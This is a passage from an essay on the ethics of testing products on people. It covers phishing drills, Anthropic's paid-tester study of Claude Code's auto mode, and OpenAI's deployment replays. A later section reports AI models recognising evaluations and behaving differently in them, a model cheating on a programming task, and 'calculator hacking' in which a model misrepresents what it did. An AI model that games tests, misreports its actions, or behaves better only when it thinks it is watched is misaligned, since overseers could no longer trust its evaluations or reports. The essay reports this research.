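| Pay everyone a sixth | 600 | $10,000 | $6 million | $0.60 |
| Pay those whose records meet the criteria | 130 | $60,000 | $7.8 million | $0.78 |

The first rule is the usual standard in American civil courts, and here it lets the company injure a hundred people without paying anything. Paying everyone in full compensates all hundred, but five-sixths of the money goes to people the feature didn't harm. With one-sixth shares, the company pays for exactly the harm its feature caused, which gives it the right incentive, but each person it injured gets much too little.

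The last rule works much like the vaccine fund's list of injuries and is probably the best of the four for cash payments. It would still miss 20 of the injured people, so the fund could also offer free treatment to all 600. At $5,000 each, this would add $3 million, or 30 cents per exposed user. Few people would pretend to be in crisis to get counselling, so the fund could require much less proof before offering it. CIOMS makes free treatment a basic part of what sponsors owe.

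None of this can work unless users know they were in a test. The company would have to tell them by the end of the test and explain how to claim. Somebody also has to find out that there were a hundred extra crises. The company could do this with a comparison group of ten million similar users on the old version, because chance alone would usually produce a difference of no more than about 65.

A company that has to pay for the harm it discovers has a reason not to look for it. The fund could remove that reason by presuming that the test caused a crisis whenever the company kept no comparison group or lost the relevant records. In this example, a company that didn't look would owe $36 million instead of $7.8 million.

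## Phishing drills, paid testers and when realism is worth the risk

Many employers test their staff with fake phishing emails. A real phishing email imitates a trusted sender to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Like the Hawthorn shooter drill, these tests rely on surprise, though most are far milder. The reasoning is that staff who expect a fake email will look out for it, so only a surprise test can show how they would act on an ordinary working day.

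### Phishing drills at UC San Diego Health

The US health department recommends that medium and large healthcare organisations send fake phishing emails every month. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues examined whether this protects anyone. They analysed eight months of drills involving 19,789 employees at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian medical centre, in 2023.

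The hospital randomly divided staff into five groups and sent each employee one fake email a month, using ten different emails in all. In four groups, anyone who clicked on the link saw a page of advice about phishing. The page was either plain or interactive, and its advice was either general or about the email the person had just fallen for. In the control group, people who clicked saw only an error message.

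The trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was probably real, but the choice of email affected click rates far more. A message about their Outlook password drew clicks from 1.8% of recipients, while one about vacation policy drew clicks from 30.8%. Over the eight months, 56% of staff clicked at least once.

A gain of 1.7 points does little to stop an attacker who needs only one click. Suppose a criminal writes to 100 employees, and training lowers the chance that each one clicks from 10% to 8.3%. Then

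chance of at least one click without training = 1 − 0.9^100 ≈ 99.997%

chance of at least one click with training = 1 − 0.917^100 ≈ 99.98%

More than half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and staff completed the training in only 24% of visits. People who had completed an interactive page were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful to begin with. Staff who completed several plain pages did worse with each one. The hospital's compulsory annual security course didn't seem to help either, since staff who had just taken it clicked about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

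The trial was still worth running. The hospital already sent its staff fake emails, so adding a control group added little burden for them and showed that the practice achieved very little. Staff knew that drills took place, though not when, and the hospital assured them that the results would not affect their jobs. But the only debriefing was the training pages, so people in the control group who clicked may never have learned that the email was fake.

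The university's ethics board decided that the analysis was not human subjects research because the data already existed and was anonymous. Cornell gave a similar reason for not reviewing Facebook's mood experiment. That reason is more convincing here because the drills were an established practice, although UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don't Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* credits the research team, some of whom worked for the hospital, with developing the emails.

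### A false Ebola alert at UC Santa Cruz

On Sunday 18 August 2024, employees at another University of California campus received a phishing drill from the university's information security team. The email was headed "Emergency Notification: Ebola Virus Case on Campus" and said a staff member had caught the virus after visiting South Africa.

UC Santa Cruz's health centre had to reassure people that there was no Ebola on the same day as the university's phishing drill, according to the campus notice *Phishing email with misleading health information* (2024). Lookout Santa Cruz reported that the head of information security, Brian Hall, apologised on Monday for causing "unnecessary panic, potentially undermining trust in public health messaging". He also acknowledged that the email had spread harmful misinformation about South Africa.

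Alicia Riley, a sociologist at the university who studies deaths from infectious disease, believed the email at first. She asked colleagues whether they had received it too, and messaged a friend who had worked in Liberia during the Ebola outbreak there. When she reported the email, she learned from a reply beginning "Good news" that she had identified a simulated phishing email. Although she had passed the test, it had alarmed her and taken up part of her Sunday.

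The university had reason to worry about phishing. One real campaign compromised more than 300 of its email accounts, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Phishing attacks targeting UCSC employees and students*. The drill was based on a real incident, as the dean of undergraduate education told staff in *Update on phishing scams and cybersecurity* (Hughey, 2024). But the threat being real doesn't mean a drill reduces it, and the San Diego results give little reason to expect that this one helped much.

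The drill also didn't need to mention Ebola to be realistic. The two emails that fooled the most people in San Diego were about vacation policy and the dress code. Criminals do exploit fear, but a university that copies them loses trust it will need in a real outbreak. Some staff may now hesitate over a genuine emergency notice.

Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) compares phishing tests to early fire drills, some of which surprised people as though the fire were real. Google says these drills were more likely to injure people than to help them survive a fire. Survival rates rose when buildings got wider doors, lighted exit signs and, later, sprinklers. US government rules require Google to run annual phishing tests, and Google complains that some of these rules make companies let the fake emails past their filters. Staff then receive emails that the filters might have stopped,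 and overload the security team with reports.

Google would prefer an email that begins by saying it is a phishing drill and asks the reader to report it. The company could then measure how many people know how to report an email and how quickly the first report arrives. It would not learn how many people would have clicked, but it can safely assume that somebody would. The speed of the first report is more useful to know, because a quick report lets the security team warn everyone else.

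### Anthropic's paid testers

Anthropic studied a similar lapse of attention without testing anyone at their own job unawares. Its programming assistant, Claude Code, has traditionally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, many of them probably by reflex. In August 2026 the company announced that "auto mode" would replace the requests by default on most individual and team plans. In this mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classes as dangerous.

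*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to compare the check with human review. The testers worked in an environment the vendor had set up for the study, away from their own code. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which could not run even if the tester approved it.

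| Who caught the dangerous command | Number of commands | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both the tester and auto mode | 137 | 13.0% |
| Only auto mode | 800 | 76.0% |
| Only the tester | 6 | 0.6% |
| Neither | 110 | 10.4% |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than auto mode did alone. Testers caught about 17% early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the early and late figures compare different people. Those who got through 50 requests may have been hastier from the start, but fatigue probably explains at least part of the drop.

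The testers had less at stake than people do on their own projects. Someone whose own database is in danger might read more carefully, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. But the testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful. In real use, people also seem to approve these requests without much thought. According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of its permission requests.

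Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety software had flagged. In 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, it found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work.

Anthropic wanted to change the default, and it published these results in its announcement of the change. In a blog post with the same title, Willison (2026) agreed that people can't keep reviewing constant requests properly, but noted that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands and asked for more independent confirmation of its safety. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an outside test of an earlier version, found that it missed 81% of dangerous actions in tasks designed to be ambiguous.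 This doesn't contradict Anthropic's 89%, because that figure came from clearly dangerous commands, but it shows how much the result depends on the examples.

Even with these limits, the study could inform a decision about millions of sessions without putting anyone's files at risk. If Anthropic had instead slipped false commands into customers' real work, some customers would have spent hours looking for an attack that never happened. The company would have learned more about how people behave when their own work is at stake, but the gap between the methods was 75 percentage points, so this was unlikely to change which one looked safer.

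### Agreeing in advance to be deceived

The study was blind, so the participants knew they were being studied but not which behaviour the researchers were measuring. The false command also misled the testers about what Claude was asking to do, and agreeing to be evaluated is not quite the same as agreeing to be misled in this way.

Researchers can ask people to agree to be deceived, an approach sometimes called authorised deception. They say beforehand that something in the study will be false or incomplete, without saying what. They also describe the worst that could happen and promise to explain everything at the end. Anyone who dislikes the idea can decline. Anthropic, for example, could have told its testers that one thing they saw would be misleading and that nothing they approved could damage their computers.

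A warning like this might make people suspicious and spoil the result. Researchers can test for this by giving half the volunteers the full warning and the other half a vaguer one. If both groups catch about the same share of dangerous commands, later studies can use the full warning.

Afterwards, the researchers debrief the participants. They explain what was false and why, answer questions, offer help to anyone who is upset and let people withdraw their data. Participants can also learn about their own habits from the debriefing. A programmer who has just approved a command that could have wiped a disk will learn from it only if somebody tells them. Anthropic's announcement does not mention a debriefing.

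Staff who agree in advance to phishing drills agree only to the kinds of deception they could reasonably have expected. Accepting occasional fake emails about parcels does not mean accepting a false report of a deadly disease. Employees may also find it hard to refuse the drills. An employer could let staff representatives rule out subjects such as illness, layoffs and pay, and could let anyone opt out. Criminals would still use those subjects, but the employer can teach staff openly about such scams.

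Nobody can consent to deception on behalf of others. If a volunteer forwards a false health warning to their family, the family becomes part of the test without consenting.

### What volunteers can't reveal

Some faults are too rare for any group of volunteers to find. If a feature seriously harms one user in 100,000, a study with 1,053 people has about a 1% chance of including a case. Volunteers also do the tasks researchers give them, so a study can miss the unplanned ways the public uses a feature. These are good reasons to test under live conditions, but a company can get some of the same information from past conversations.

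OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a way to test a new model without showing its replies to users. The company takes real ChatGPT conversations, removes the old model's last reply and has the new model write another. Software then checks the new replies for misbehaviour. This is close to a shadow test, except that it uses recorded traffic. OpenAI analysed about 1.3 million conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who allow it to use their data to improve its models.

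The replays predicted real behaviour fairly well. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) looked at kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common after a release. Where they could compare replays with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. The usual tests were right 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

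Replays can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. A fault that appears once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of turning up in a replay of one million. OpenAI also replays only one reply per conversation, so it can't see how a person would have responded. If someone had thought to check for flattery, replaying messages from before the April 2025 update might have revealed that the new version flattered people more, but it could not have shown how weeks of flattery affected them.

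### Models that suspect a test

Testers of AI models have another reason to want realism, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked them which was which. Each model's score was the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three large companies in the study did better than its predecessors.

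Noticing a test doesn't always change what a model does. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), Hsu and Arnesen of OpenAI compared how six models behaved in safety tests with how they behaved in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed the results considerably, whether or not the stated purpose was true.

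Newer models may be more sensitive to being told they are being tested. When a researcher who posts as peralice told Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 that a programming task was part of a benchmark, the share of attempts in which it cheated fell from 34% to 7%. The same statement had little effect on the previous version, Fable 5.1. This result comes from a single task, and peralice calls the work "very tentative" in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026).

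It can also be hard to tell how much a model's awareness of being tested has distorted a company's own tests. Anthropic found signs that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit records for Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the company for hardly estimating whether this made the model behave better or worse. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in another case, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

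So testers can't assume that either good or bad results will carry over to real use. But a test can look real to the model without putting real people at risk. In OpenAI's replays, GPT-5.2 took simulated conversations for tests 5.1% of the time and real ones 5.4% of the time. It recognised traditional tests almost every time.

Agents are harder to fool because they use websites, files and other tools that respond to them. OpenAI had another AI model imitate those tools, using records of how they had behaved. When the imitating model had enough of these records, a model trying to tell its imitations from the real tools did no better than chance. Testers who want an agent to believe it is on the open internet can therefore often simulate the internet, which is much safer than giving the agent a real connection, as the UK AI Security Institute did in July 2026.

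Testing on live users is still necessary to answer some questions about people, such as whether someone in distress calls a helpline after ChatGPT changes models, and to detect harms too rare to appear in smaller tests. Making the model believe that a test is real use is usually not a good enough reason to expose the public to risk.

### Eight ways to test, in order of exposure

A company can arrange its options roughly by how many people they expose and how much choice those people have.

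| Test | Who is exposed | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Nobody | Whether the system has faults the company already knows to look for |
| Simulated users, played by AI models or actors | Nobody who is not acting | Faults that build up over a long conversation |
| Shadow tests | Nobody sees the output, but users lose some privacy | How common faults are in real traffic |
| Paid volunteers | People who agreed, away from their own accounts and work | How people react |
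| Employees | Staff, who may find it hard to refuse | Problems that appear in daily work |
| Opt-in users | People who chose to try it, and those around them | Behaviour when something real is at stake |
| A small random share of users | People who did not choose | Effects on those who would never volunteer |
| Everyone | All users and many bystanders | Very rare harms |

Hans Jonas would probably have recruited a company's own employees as testers before paid volunteers, because employees understand the system better. But volunteers can work in a separate environment and leave without worrying about their careers. Jonas's order may be better for a test that is more dangerous than inconvenient.

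The table assumes that the system can't reach outsiders. An agent with an open internet connection can harm a stranger even when its testers consider the test offline, so cutting that connection comes before any of these steps.

Auto mode followed part of this sequence. *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes how Anthropic tested it internally, then first offered it to customers as a preview on one type of plan. Before making auto mode the default for many more people, the company had results from paid testers, outside attackers and customers who had chosen to use it. It also announced the change a week ahead and let users switch back.

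### When to expose more people

A company should move to a riskier kind of test only if the results could change what it does. The easiest way to check is to list the possible results beforehand, with the decision each would lead to. At UC San Diego Health, a large benefit from the training would have been a reason to keep it, and a tiny one a reason to drop it. It is hard to think of any result from the Ebola email that would have changed what the university did. Whether 5% or 50% of staff had clicked, the university would presumably have told them to be careful with links.

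Any harm should also be small and easy to reverse. A company can restore a deleted file if it keeps a copy, and can apologise for a poor answer, but it can't undo a suicide. If a test could cause that kind of harm, the company should stay with safer methods for longer. Once it has exhausted those, it should turn to volunteers who understand the danger, with treatment and compensation arranged in advance.

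Finally, the company needs a stopping rule that states how much harm will end the test. It has to set that limit before the test starts, because people who have worked on a product for months can find reasons to continue. Somebody also has to watch for the harm and have the authority to stop the test without asking the people who want to launch.

These conditions can also justify running a test. If the company has learned all it can from safer methods and the next test meets every condition, refusing to run it leaves people without a safeguard that might help them. The steps need not take long, as a company can complete several in a few days.

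### Comparing harm averted with harm risked

Suppose a company's programming tool has a million users, and each month one in 1,000 of them loses a day's work by approving a bad command. The company has built an automated check to replace human approval. It thinks there is a 20% chance that the check would halve these losses and an 80% chance that it would double them. The company won't adopt the check without a live test, so it is considering a one-month trial on 100,000 users.

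If the check works, adopting it would save 500 days of work a month, or 6,000 in the first year. If it doesn't, the test itself would cost users 100 extra days. On average, then,

harm averted = 0.2 × 6,000 = 1,200 days

harm risked = 0.8 × 100 = 80 days

The test looks well worth running, and it is large enough to give a clear result, because the company should expect about 50 losses if the check works and 200 if it doesn't, compared with the usual 100.

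However, both probabilities and the size of the harm are guesses. OpenAI's replays were usually off by a factor of about 1.5, but some forecasts were much worse. The worst for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many. If the programming company had underestimated the damage from a failed test by as much, the loss would be 2,100 days instead of 100. The company might also have overestimated its chance of success.

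| Chance that the check works | Extra days lost if it fails | Average harm averted | Average harm risked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 1,200 days | 80 days |
| 20% | 2,100 | 1,200 days | 1,680 days |
| 2% | 100 | 120 days | 98 days |
| 2% | 2,100 | 120 days | 2,058 days |

The company can't tell beforehand which row describes its situation. With the original guesses, the benefit is 15 times the risk, but in the last row the risk is 17 times the benefit. Calculating the averages more precisely would not help, because the inputs are uncertain.

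A small first stage with a stopping rule helps much more. Suppose the company starts with 1,000 users and stops if six of them lose a day's work. It would normally expect one such loss in a month. If the check is as harmful as the company feared, it would expect two, and it would stop early only about 2% of the time. If the check is 21 times as harmful as feared, it would expect 22 and reach six in little more than a week, so users would lose about six days of work instead of 2,100. This works because a lost day of programming is easy to notice and trace to a command. A chatbot's effect on someone's mental health is much harder to see, so a company testing for that would have to contact users and ask.

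The stopping rule doesn't correct an inflated estimate of the chance of success, and the people who built the check are likely to overestimate that chance. The company could ask someone who gains nothing from the launch to make the estimate, then compare it with what happened.
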